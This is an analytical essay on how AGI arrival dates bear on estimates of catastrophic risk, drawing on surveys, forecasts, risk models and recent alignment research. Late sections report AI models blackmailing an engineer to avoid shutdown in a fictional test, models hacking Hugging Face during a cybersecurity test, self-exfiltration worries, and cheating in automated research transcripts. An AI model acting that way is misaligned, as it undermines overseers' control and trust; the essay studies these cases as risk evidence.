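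The interviewees were relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Kokotajlo compared his longer timelines to getting a better prognosis from a doctor, while the situation remained basically the same. The comparison is apt, and it allows for a somewhat lower p(doom), because a patient with five years to live instead of two has the same disease but a better chance that someone will find a treatment in time. How much better that chance is depends on whether anyone is working on a treatment, and Kokotajlo thought that AI policy was getting worse. He has since shortened his timelines again.

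The interviewees welcomed the extra time but worried that Washington was overreacting to a few disappointing products, which put at risk the progress they had made on regulation, such as California's first major AI safety law. Lovely saw this mixture of relief and frustration as close to a contradiction, but the two attitudes are compatible, because a delay is worth less if the news that lengthens people's timelines also leads governments to conclude that there is nothing to prepare for.

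Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under human control, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence" and had never depended on AGI being close. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that even after the recent changes, most people in the field expected AGI within a few years to 20 years, whereas they had once expected it to take many decades. She thought the possibility of AGI in even the next 30 years would be enough to justify having many people work on safety.

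Russell and Toner were mainly explaining why the work is still urgent, which is separate from whether the probability of catastrophe has changed. Someone could agree with both of them and still lower an estimate from 30% to 25% because the work now has more time to succeed. Most of the interviewees reported only slight delays, though, which should probably have only a slight effect.

### When a missing AGI counts as disproof

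Two Trump administration officials drew a much stronger conclusion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the administration's AI czar, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong."

If AGI is not imminent, anyone who predicted a catastrophe within a year or two was wrong, but we learn almost nothing about how dangerous AGI will be when it arrives. Sacks and Krishnan treated a claim about timing as the whole warning, a confusion Russell addresses in his reply. Kokotajlo called their statements "deranged and/or dishonest."

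A more reasonable version of their argument is that people who keep getting dates wrong may have poor judgement about AI in general, so we might trust them less about the danger too. But *AI 2027* placed its most dramatic events in 2027. GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025 could make that date less likely, but it could not prove it wrong. The scenario's forecasters now expect automated AI research in 2027.

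Krishnan's word "distraction" also concerns priorities. If AGI were 50 years away, governments would have good reason to focus more on the harms AI is already doing, even if they thought AGI would eventually be very dangerous. Longer timelines can therefore justify less urgency without any change in p(doom). That position is respectable, but "proven wrong" is a much stronger claim.

### Estimates that moved for other reasons

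Some people have publicly given reasons unrelated to longer timelines for lowering their estimates. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor reported lowering theirs from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had, to their surprise, led governments to take AI seriously. Their timelines had not changed. They had also become less worried about what misaligned AI might do in the following five years and more worried about people misusing AI.

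This drop of five points is a useful comparison for Young's revision. It is slightly larger than his four-point drop, but it cuts the odds of doom by only about a fifth, which a single surprising development could plausibly do. People often hope that a delay will lead governments to pay more attention, and here that attention lowered the estimate even though AGI was not expected any later.

Other forum members didn't fit the pattern of longer timelines and lower risk. One said that language models had both shortened their timelines and lowered their p(doom). Another had become more pessimistic over the past year, largely because of longer timelines. They expected that if AGI took longer to arrive, it would be a different kind of AI that did more of its reasoning in internal numerical states instead of readable text. Much current safety work relies on people being able to read a model's reasoning,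 so such an AGI might be harder to monitor. The same person acknowledged that these systems might prove so hard to build that AI never became capable enough to be a threat.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, came closer than anyone quoted so far to estimating how much preparation affects the risk. His *My AI Opinions* (2026) estimates a difference of 20 percentage points in p(doom) between having a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and having a mediocre team that must hurry because its company treats it as an afterthought.

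Alexander was comparing two cases, not revising an earlier figure, and the 20 points between them reflect more than the extra years. The better case also has better researchers, more computing power and a company that cares about the result. If a company gave its mediocre team five more years but kept ignoring it, most of the difference might remain. Still, Alexander's estimate suggests that a revision like Young's would have been more convincing if Young had said what people would do with the added time and how many points that would take off the estimate.

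### What happened to the estimates in 2026

When AI progress sped up in 2026 and AGI forecasts moved earlier, anyone who had lowered their p(doom) because AGI seemed further away had reason to raise it. Many people publicly shortened their timelines again, including the researcher who lost the bet to Kokotajlo. It is much harder to find anyone who published a lower p(doom) because of the slowdown and then a higher one because it had ended.

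Some people may have made the correction privately. Others may never have lowered their figure by enough to notice. People may also be more willing to announce a change when the news is good. There are too few recorded cases to tell these explanations apart.

People who said they had become more worried in 2026 often gave reasons other than timelines. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organisation and had previously put their p(doom) between 5% and 15%, on what they called an emotional basis. They had scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to copy itself out of a laboratory during a test. They now think they were wrong to dismiss the more extreme fears, and blame their lack of technical understanding and their wish for a position they could live with emotionally.

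*The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people became far more alarmed after incidents at OpenAI. The company had trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it discovered this only after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz thinks people were right to become more alarmed, given what they had previously believed about how hard alignment is and how closely the leading companies supervise their models. Those beliefs concern how well companies would manage a dangerous system, and expecting AGI a few years later would not have made the discovery any less worrying.

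## Why later does not by itself mean less likely

Few of the people who lowered their estimates showed how a later date had led them to a smaller number. The calculation that connects the two is short. Divide the future into periods. For each period, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in it by the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives then, and add up the results. If *a* is the chance of arrival in a period and *r* is the risk given arrival in that period, then

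risk at any time = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃ + …

with one term for each period. Risk by a date comes from the same sum, stopped at that date. The chances of arrival need not add up to 100%. Whatever remains is the chance that nobody ever builds AGI, and it adds nothing to the risk.

### Delay when the danger stays the same

Suppose AGI will certainly arrive at some point and has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it does. The total risk of catastrophe is then 40%, whether people expect AGI in 2030 or in 2130. Someone who lowers their probability of arrival before 2040 from 60% to 30% should halve their estimate of the risk before 2040, from 24% to 12%, but keep their estimate of the total risk at 40%. The total falls only if they also come to think AGI may never arrive. A one-in-four chance that it never does would lower the total to 30%.

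If the danger does depend on the date, a delay changes p(doom) by the probability that moves to later years times the difference in risk between the earlier and later years. Moving 20 points of probability from years with a 60% risk to years with a 50% risk lowers p(doom) by two points. p(doom) falls a lot only if much of the probability moves and the later years are much safer.

Some people conclude that arguing about dates is a distraction. They think superintelligence is equally dangerous whether it comes in five years or twenty, and that it matters only that it will probably come within the lifetime of people alive today. Russell's remark about imminence is a milder version of this argument. The argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger because AGI isn't close, but it is hard to accept literally. People who make it also tend to say that researchers can start making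 progress on the problem now. If so, researchers should have made more progress after twenty years than after five, and the danger should be lower. The argument also still depends on dates, because superintelligence in 2150 would not come within the lifetime of people alive today.

### A worked example from 2022

Researchers had often surveyed people about AI risk and timelines, but Eli Lifland knew of no survey of how people's risk estimates depended on when AGI arrived. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) invited members of two online forums to give a probability of existential catastrophe for each of five periods in which AGI might arrive. He also published his own answers and a rough probability of arrival in each period. The last two columns below show the effect of halving each of his arrival probabilities before 2040 and moving the other half past 2060.

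| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Contribution to total risk (points) | Chance after the delay | Contribution after the delay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.5% | 0.325 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 | 4% | 2.4 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 | 14% | 7.7 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 | 56.5% | 25.425 |
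| Total | 100% | | 50.45 | 100% | 48.35 |

Lifland's original total of 50.45% is close to the 50% he started from. The match only weakly supports the individual figures, because he had the overall number in mind when he turned his intuitions into percentages.

Arrival before 2040 accounts for 20.85 points of the total. This is an upper limit on his estimate of the risk from AGI by 2040, since an AGI that arrived in 2039 might not cause a catastrophe until after 2040. The delay halves those points to about 10.4, so an estimate with a 2040 deadline would also fall by half, which looks like a large change of mind.

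The total risk, meaning the risk at any time, falls by only 2.1 points. The delay moves 18.5 points of probability from years with an average risk of about 56% to years with a risk of 45%. The difference is a little over 11 points, and 18.5% of that is 2.1. If the same probability had moved to "never", the total risk would have fallen to about 40%, so in this example doubt that AGI will ever arrive lowers it five times as much as a delay of several decades. Even if Lifland became certain that AGI would not come before 2060, his total would still be 45%.

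These results depend on how steeply Lifland's risk figures decline, and they decline gently, by five points from each period to the next. He thought timelines mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", mainly because a delay would give researchers longer to do hard technical work. One reader pointed out that he hadn't defined AGI. If the bar for AGI is low, the risks should probably be lower, and Lifland himself doubted that the first misaligned AGI would then be enough to cause a catastrophe.

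Other people who answered the poll gave very different figures. Metaculus, a forecasting website, then ran a public version, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The next table combines several sets of risk figures with Lifland's original probabilities for when AGI arrives, and applies the same delay to each. The totals are not the forecasters' own p(doom)s, because the forecasters would have chosen different dates.

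| Whose risk figures | Before 2025 | 2025 to 2030 | 2030 to 2040 | 2040 to 2060 | After 2060 | Total | Total after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 60.7% | 55.3% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 34.6% | 31.5% |
| Metaculus forecasters | 50% | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% | 22.0% | 18.6% |
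| Another respondent | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 31.7% | 37.1% |

Kokotajlo's total falls by the most percentage points, because he thought AGI in the late 2020s would be far more dangerous than AGI in the 2040s. The Metaculus total falls by the largest proportion, about 15%. But the Metaculus forecasters have little at stake, because the question isn't due to resolve until 2125. Their last forecast period also stops at the end of 2099.

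The last respondent's total goes up, because this person thought AGI would be three times as dangerous after 2060 as in the 2030s. On that view, a long delay would mean missing the safest period. The respondent didn't explain why and may have filled in the online poll carelessly, but the answer is coherent, since the danger doesn't have to fall with time.

Real revisions usually move much less probability than this example does. After GPT-5, Greenblatt moved only ten percentage points of probability to later dates, five of them by just a few years. If we apply his 2022 risk figures, this lowers his estimate of the risk of catastrophe at any time by less than two points, even if the other five all moved past 2060. The comparison is rough, since he was forecasting automated AI research rather than AGI and may have changed his mind about the risks since 2022. But it suggests that this revision,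 which drew attention among forecasters, gave very little reason for optimism.

The same holds when timelines shorten. Suppose Lifland had kept his 2022 risk figures but now put 60% on AGI before 2030, 30% on the 2030s and 10% on the two decades after that. His estimate of the risk of catastrophe at any time would rise by about seven points, to 57.5%. The part that comes from AGI arriving before 2040 would rise from 20.85 points to 52.5. Such a forecast is alarming mostly because the danger would arrive so soon. That is a good reason to hurry but a much weaker reason to think catastrophe is more likely overall.

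### Deadlines in published estimates

Published risk estimates often have a deadline that readers don't notice. If someone's median date for AGI is 2038 and they see a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than a century, their estimate of the risk by 2038 leaves out the half of possible futures in which AGI hasn't arrived by then, while their estimate for the next hundred years leaves out only a tenth.

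In a widely cited 2022 report on whether AI might seek power and take it from humanity, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities. The first, which included a deadline, was a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems able to make plans and carry them out at a high level in important fields. The other five covered such things as whether people would have strong incentives to build these systems and whether misaligned ones would end up disempowering nearly everyone. Their product is about 8%, so the final estimate was about 5%.

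If Carlsmith had put the first probability at 40%, his answer would have been about 3%, even if he thought the systems were just as dangerous. His estimate doesn't count any risk from systems that first become feasible in 2071. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the 8% is a better starting point for judging how much danger he saw in the technology itself.

Liam Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, used an earlier deadline in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). He went through 11 claims from Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, and gave probabilities to most of them. Any of the claims would be a reason not to expect doom, and the first is that AGI isn't coming soon. Robins took "soon" to mean by 2040, a date he called totally arbitrary, and gave the claim a 15% chance of being true. His final figure was the chance that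 AI dooms humanity by 2040, so it excluded any doom caused by AGI that arrived in 2041.

Robins's estimate was 30.63% before some adjustments. If he had raised the chance that AGI would not arrive by the 2040 deadline from 15% to 50%, and changed nothing else, it would have dropped to 18%. He seems not to have kept the deadline in mind throughout, since he wrote that a long gap between AGI and superintelligence wouldn't really affect his p(doom), only how soon doom would come. That is true of risk with no time limit, but a twenty-year gap would move most of the danger past 2040.

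Robins then multiplied the figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters saw little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. Together, these adjustments cut it by more than a factor of ten, to 2.76%.

Fourteen months later, Robins (2026) published a much higher number in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He gives his earlier estimate as 3.38% and the figure before adjustments as about 37.5%. The difference from the 2025 version probably comes from the claim that AI won't try to conquer the universe. Robins gave it 50% then, but the new post lists it at 25%, "same as before".

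Most of the rise in Robins's estimate, from about 3% to 17% in a year of rapid AI progress, came from a change of method, as he says, rather than from shorter timelines. He had also lowered the chance that AGI would miss the 2040 deadline, from 15% to 5%. But he now thought it had been a mistake to discount his estimate because earlier prophets of doom were wrong or because officials were silent. He kept only the superforecasters' forecast as a reason to lower it. Instead of multiplying his estimate by 0.2, he took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their figure of 0.88% and 40% on his own of 42.22%.

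Applying the new method to Robins's old figure of 37.5% gives about 15.5%, so roughly 12 of the 14 points came from the method. The other two came from the rise in his own figure to 42.2%, which was almost entirely because he thought AGI more likely to arrive by 2040. Dividing each figure by his probability of AGI by 2040 gives a risk of about 44% in both years, assuming AGI arrives by then. He had become more doubtful that intelligence brings moral goodness but more hopeful that people would catch and stop a misaligned AGI, and these changes nearly cancelled out. So Robins thought AGI about as dangerous in 2026 as in 2025, even though his published p(doom) had grown fivefold.

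The weighted average also mixes deadlines and definitions. The superforecasters' 0.88% is their chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Robins built his own estimate around AGI by 2040. Using their 2100 figure of 2.4% would have made his answer about 18.3%, but that change matters less than his choice of a 60% weight, which he admitted was largely arbitrary. His estimate has also moved quickly for other reasons. In a debate that Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, it rose from 3% to 8% after the two argued about, among other things, whether intelligence naturally leads to moral goodness.

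Estimates with a fixed end date also shrink simply because time passes. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% every year, the risk by 2040 would be about 25% at the start of 2026 and about 10% at the start of 2035. Phrases such as Hubinger's "within the next decade" avoid this, because the deadline moves forward each time someone repeats them. Anyone who compares an old estimate with a new one has to check which kind of deadline each has.

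### What happened in surveys when the dates moved

If AI researchers generally believed that earlier arrival meant more danger, their estimates of doom should have risen when they brought their dates forward. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on this, from surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In the 14 months between the surveys, respondents as a group moved the year by which they gave a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers from 2060 to 2047.

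If anything, the researchers became less worried as their timelines grew shorter. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years, as it had been in a 2016 survey. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Grace and colleagues had told respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point and asked about their long-run effect. The question set no deadline and excluded the possibility that the machines would never arrive, which rules out two of the three ways timelines can affect an estimate. The answers could have changed only if people's expectations of how dangerous the arrival would be had changed.

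This is some evidence against a strong link between dates and danger, but little evidence against a weak one. Lifland's estimate of the risk was 55% for the 2030s and 50% for the following two decades, a drop of about a tenth. A change of that proportion to a 5% estimate would be half a percentage point, and most people who answer "5%" would not bother to write 5.5% after bringing their dates forward. Between the surveys, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT, and governments began to discuss regulating AI, which may have reassured some respondents. Different people took part each time, and in 2023 the team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, although authors from the new venues had similar opinions.

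In 2023 the team also asked directly about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, using several versions of the question. Of the respondents given a 100-year limit, 41% put the probability above 10%, compared with 47% of those given no limit. A gap this small makes sense if most respondents expect AGI well within the century, because a 100-year limit would then exclude very little of the risk.

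A nearer deadline would be hard to use with these surveys because the dates depend so heavily on wording. The 50% year was 2047 when the researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task, but 2116 when they asked about every occupation. It is difficult to see how doing every occupation could take nearly seventy years longer than doing every task. With a 5% risk given arrival, the risk from machines that arrive by 2047 would be 2.5% based on the answers about tasks, and much lower based on those about occupations.

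These answers also predate the reports about Orion. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys. Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round should be out soon.

People who work on existential risk tend to give higher risk estimates if they expect AGI sooner, but the link is weak. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the year by which AGI was as likely as not. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. The 2100 deadline can't explain much of this correlation, because nobody's date was later than 2045. Some people may also be temperamentally inclined to expect both faster progress and worse results,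 which could explain the link.

A stronger link appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

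| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The ratio between the two scenarios is more than twelve to one for 2030 and five to one for the later dates. If slow progress only postponed an equally dangerous AGI, the ratio would keep shrinking as the deadline moved out, and most of the gap should have closed by 2100, when AGI would probably have arrived in both scenarios.

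The other possibility is that experts think AGI may not arrive this century if progress is slow. That would explain a fivefold difference only if AGI by 2100 were about a fifth as likely in the slow scenario as in the rapid one. This is hard to reconcile with the 80% chance the same panel had recently given to AGI before 2100, unless the experts thought slow progress very unlikely. So the median expert probably thinks AGI is safer if it comes later. In their written answers, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

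The table can't be read as p(doom), because its figures are medians of separate answers and a disaster from which humanity recovers would count. It does show that danger need not end soon after AGI arrives. In the rapid scenario, half of the century's risk comes after 2050, at least twenty years after AI can match the best humans.

### What late arrival reveals and what delay causes

A forecaster can have two different reasons for thinking AGI would be less dangerous in 2050 than in 2030. The first is that people might use the extra twenty years to make it safer. The second is that AGI not arriving until 2050 would be evidence about what kind of world we live in. Today's methods may have turned out to be inadequate, so that AGI had to be built another way, or governments may have been unusually willing to hold companies back.

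Suppose we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds. In the first, today's methods are enough, AGI arrives in 2030, and the risk of catastrophe is 60%. In the second, researchers need new ideas, AGI arrives in 2050, and the risk is 40%, because the new kind of AI happens to be easier to control. Suppose also that extra time doesn't change the risk in either world. Our overall estimate of the risk is then 50%. If we learn that today's methods have stalled, we are probably in the second world and should lower our estimate to about 40%. But if governments in the first world ban AGI until 2050, the risk there is still 60%. In this example, a later date lowers our estimate only when it is evidence that we are in the second world.

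The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose twenty years of preparation lowers the risk by ten points in both worlds, but AI in the second world is harder to control. In the first world, AGI arrives in 2030 with a 50% risk of catastrophe, which a ban until 2050 would lower to 40%. In the second, AGI arrives in 2050 with a 50% risk, which would have been 60% without the preparation. A well-informed forecaster would give 50% for each date. Someone who used those two figures to judge a ban would conclude that it achieves nothing, when it would lower the risk by ten points.

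Real forecasts combine many such differences. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the world might look if companies don't fully automate AI research until 2035. Other firms or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies. China might be ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Current methods may have reached their limits, leading to a brief "AI winter" of slow progress and weak investment. Some of these changes could make AGI safer and others more dangerous, and a deliberate delay would produce only some of them. A pause in the United States might give China time to catch up, for example, but it wouldn't make current methods reach their limits.

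Lifland's figures contain the same mixture. His point about researchers having longer to work is about the effect of extra time. He was less sure how later arrival would affect cooperation between countries and companies, because the developers leading by then might not care about alignment at all. That is partly a claim about which developers would be leading if AGI came late. We can't tell from his table how much of the fall from 60% to 45% would remain if people delayed AGI on purpose.

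For someone reading about Orion in November 2024, the reports mattered as evidence about the world. If they had been right about AGI, a reader could reasonably have lowered their p(doom) without believing that anyone would use the extra time well, as long as they had some reason to think that whatever replaced pretraining would be easier to align. Hardly anyone who welcomed the news gave such a reason. Someone deciding whether to support a pause has to ask instead how much safer the same companies could make the same kind of AI with several more years.

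## How much each year of alignment research might reduce risk

In 2022 McAleese estimated that a superintelligence arriving that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. The risk would then be 42% if it arrived in 2030 and 32% if it arrived in 2040. McAleese noted that researchers had put far more effort into forecasting when advanced AI would arrive than into studying how the date affects the risk.

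### Where the two numbers come from

McAleese estimated the starting risk by first setting an upper and a lower limit. With no alignment work, the risk might be 90% or more, because most of the goals a superintelligence could have would lead it to harm people. The lower limit was Ord's estimate of 10% for the century, which already accounts for a serious effort to prevent disaster. Researchers had done some alignment work by 2022 but not much, so McAleese chose 50%, between the two limits.

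One way to estimate how much each year of alignment research reduces risk is to judge what a single year achieves and extrapolate. Another is to guess how long the whole problem would take to solve. McAleese's answers were one percentage point per year and about fifty years, counting the problem as solved once the risk had fallen to about one in a thousand. The two answers agree because they are the same guess expressed in two ways, so neither supports the other.

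McAleese was comparing AI with other threats to humanity that differ in size by factors of hundreds or thousands, so these rough figures only needed to be within a factor of ten of the truth. They are less useful for revising a p(doom), because a factor of ten in either direction is the difference between a five-year delay that lowers the risk by half a percentage point and one that removes it altogether.

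### Whether the decline is a straight line

McAleese considered several reasons why the risk might not fall at a steady rate. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so the risk might fall quickly and then level off. The field was growing, which should speed up progress, although large fields can become less productive per person. Work done closer to the arrival of superintelligence should also be more useful, because researchers will know better what kind of AI they have to align and can experiment on similar systems. McAleese guessed that these effects roughly cancel out, leaving a steady decline.

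McAleese added that progress has a steady average rate even if it is uneven. Any curve has an average rate, but we can't tell from it how much the next five years would help.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) in effect gives a better argument for the straight line. Nobody knows whether alignment will take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. If each tenfold range is about equally likely to contain the amount needed, going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of a little extra work is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work people will have done by the time they need the solution.

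Suppose each doubling of the total alignment research ever done lowers the risk by five percentage points. The returns diminish steeply, but growth in the field can offset this. If the total doubles every five years, the risk falls by one percentage point a year, which is McAleese's rate. If the field stops growing, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the risk falls more slowly.

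The table compares three possibilities, all starting from a 50% risk in 2022. The second row assumes that research removes the same share of the remaining risk each year, leaving a risk of one in a thousand after fifty years. The third assumes that the field stays at its 2022 size, and that the work done by 2022 equaled five years at that size.

| How research lowers the risk | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 | Arrival in 2055 |
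|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point a year | 42% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Same share of the remaining risk each year | 18.5% | 9.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Five points per doubling of total work, no growth in the field | 43.1% | 40.8% | 36.4% | 35.4% |

A delay from 2030 to 2035 lowers the risk by 5 points in the first row, 8.6 in the second and 2.3 in the third. A delay from 2050 to 2055 still lowers it by 5 points in the first row, but by about one point or less in the other two. McAleese also expected returns to alignment research to eventually diminish enough for the dangers of waiting to outweigh them.

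### An extra year when many already lie ahead

Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether extra safety researchers would do more good preparing for AI that arrived within 20 years or for AI that arrived 20 to 70 years away. His colleagues' median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that preparing for late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by these guesses an extra researcher would do about three times as much good preparing for early arrival.

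The result depends heavily on the last guess, which was how much more work the late problem would receive. Five people's estimates ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times, and at 1.4 the early case would be less than half as valuable. In a second model that Cotton-Barratt tried, where work done today attracts more work later, preparing for late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable.

He was deciding how to use researchers, but the formula also applies to delaying AI. If a field of constant size will have done five years' work by the time AI arrives, one more year adds 20% to the total. If it will have done 25 years' work, one more year adds 4% and lowers the risk by about a fifth as much. Someone who moves their forecast for superintelligence from 2030 to 2031 may therefore have a better reason to lower their p(doom) than someone who moves it from 2060 to 2063.

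### A race between alignment and catastrophe

A modeller with a background in health economics started from Carlsmith's chain of probabilities in an entry for a 2023 essay contest on AI risk. The chain doesn't account for when each step happens, so it leaves out the possibility that someone solves alignment before the last step.

The modeller had surveyed people concerned about AI risk the year before. On average, respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented, including a 9.7% chance of one in which the AI acts against its developers' wishes. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060.

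Going by the median answers, the solution to alignment would come a few years too late to help, but about a fifth of respondents expected alignment before catastrophe. To account for this disagreement, the modeller simulated the future thousands of times, drawing dates at random from the survey answers. The modeller kept the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that only the timing could change the result. The model also assumed that AI would arrive by 2070.

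The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. A simplified example shows why. If catastrophe would come in 2055 and alignment would be solved in 2060, the solution comes too late to prevent it. If alignment instead has a one-in-three chance of being solved in 2050 and is otherwise solved in 2065, it prevents a third of the catastrophes, even though the most likely date for solving it is five years later.

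Humanity's overall prospects improved by less than the three points, because the model also included other disasters, such as a pandemic or a permanent dictatorship. In some simulations, one of those happened before alignment was solved.

The modeller also compared AI invented in 2024 with AI invented in 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk, a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points a year, although the modeller had little confidence in that figure. This rate is a tenth of McAleese's, mostly because the modeller's starting risk was lower. As a share of the starting risk, McAleese's yearly reduction is 2% and the modeller's is about 1%.

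The simulation shows what the respondents' beliefs imply when combined properly, but it adds no new evidence about how long alignment will take. It also treats alignment as a single discovery that eliminates the danger, so it assumes that a partial solution achieves nothing and that every developer uses the full one. McAleese's steady decline has the opposite fault, because it assumes that every year of work reduces the risk, although superintelligence may be safe only once researchers have solved nearly all of the problem.

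Both models also treat time as the scarce resource. If money or skilled people are what's scarce, a delay will help only if it brings more of them.

### Research that needs years and research that needs people

McAleese thought that researchers could solve hard problems faster by splitting them into parts and working on the parts at the same time. This doesn't work when each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a research programme would take today's field ten years, and four of those years consist of steps that have to happen in order. With ten times as many researchers, the other six years would shrink to about seven months, but the whole programme would still take more than four and a half years.

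Fixing a known, measurable fault is the easiest kind of work to speed up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude work on ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Claude read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the test scores to decide what to try next. Each attempt needed about half an hour of training.

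On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Six experienced researchers working on the same fault closed 20% on average. The comparison favors Claude because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing the results. But the ability to revise repeatedly in little time is an advantage of the automated system. More than 150 attempts at reducing deception would need about three days of training if they ran one after another.

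Anthropic then tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is good evidence that some work that once took people months no longer does.

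The experiment is much weaker evidence that AI can replace years of basic research. Of Claude's proposals for sycophancy, 98% used one technique that researchers had already published. The experiment also left out failures too rare or too new to have a test. Chen and colleagues distinguish this work from problems that are hard to supervise, such as how people can check the work of systems more capable than themselves. An automated researcher could make mistakes on such problems that nobody notices. Even on the measurable faults, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

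Some of the slower research is in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into meaningful parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because the company needs to investigate misbehaviour that is already happening. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, citing disappointing progress from the ambitious approach.

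Basic research of this kind should gain the most from a delay, because adding staff can't easily make up for a lack of time. But a delay helps only if people are still doing the research, and two of the leading teams have moved some of their effort elsewhere. Their experience is also a reason not to assume that every year of research produces a similar amount of progress.

### What the years since 2024 bought

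By 2026 researchers had made some clear progress in training models to behave well. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem in Claude mostly to a gap in its training. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, and Claude had not learned how to behave when it could take actions by itself.

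The team first trained Claude on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. The team then achieved much the same improvement with a far smaller set of conversations in which a user, rather than Claude, faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. What Claude learned had therefore carried over to a very different situation.

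Other indirect methods worked. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if they had first been trained on documents describing different principles.

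Training on situations like the tests helped less than the test results suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models would have seemed equally safe on the blackmail test alone.

In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May result, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that only some methods carry over. A method that carries over to one set of tests may still fail elsewhere.

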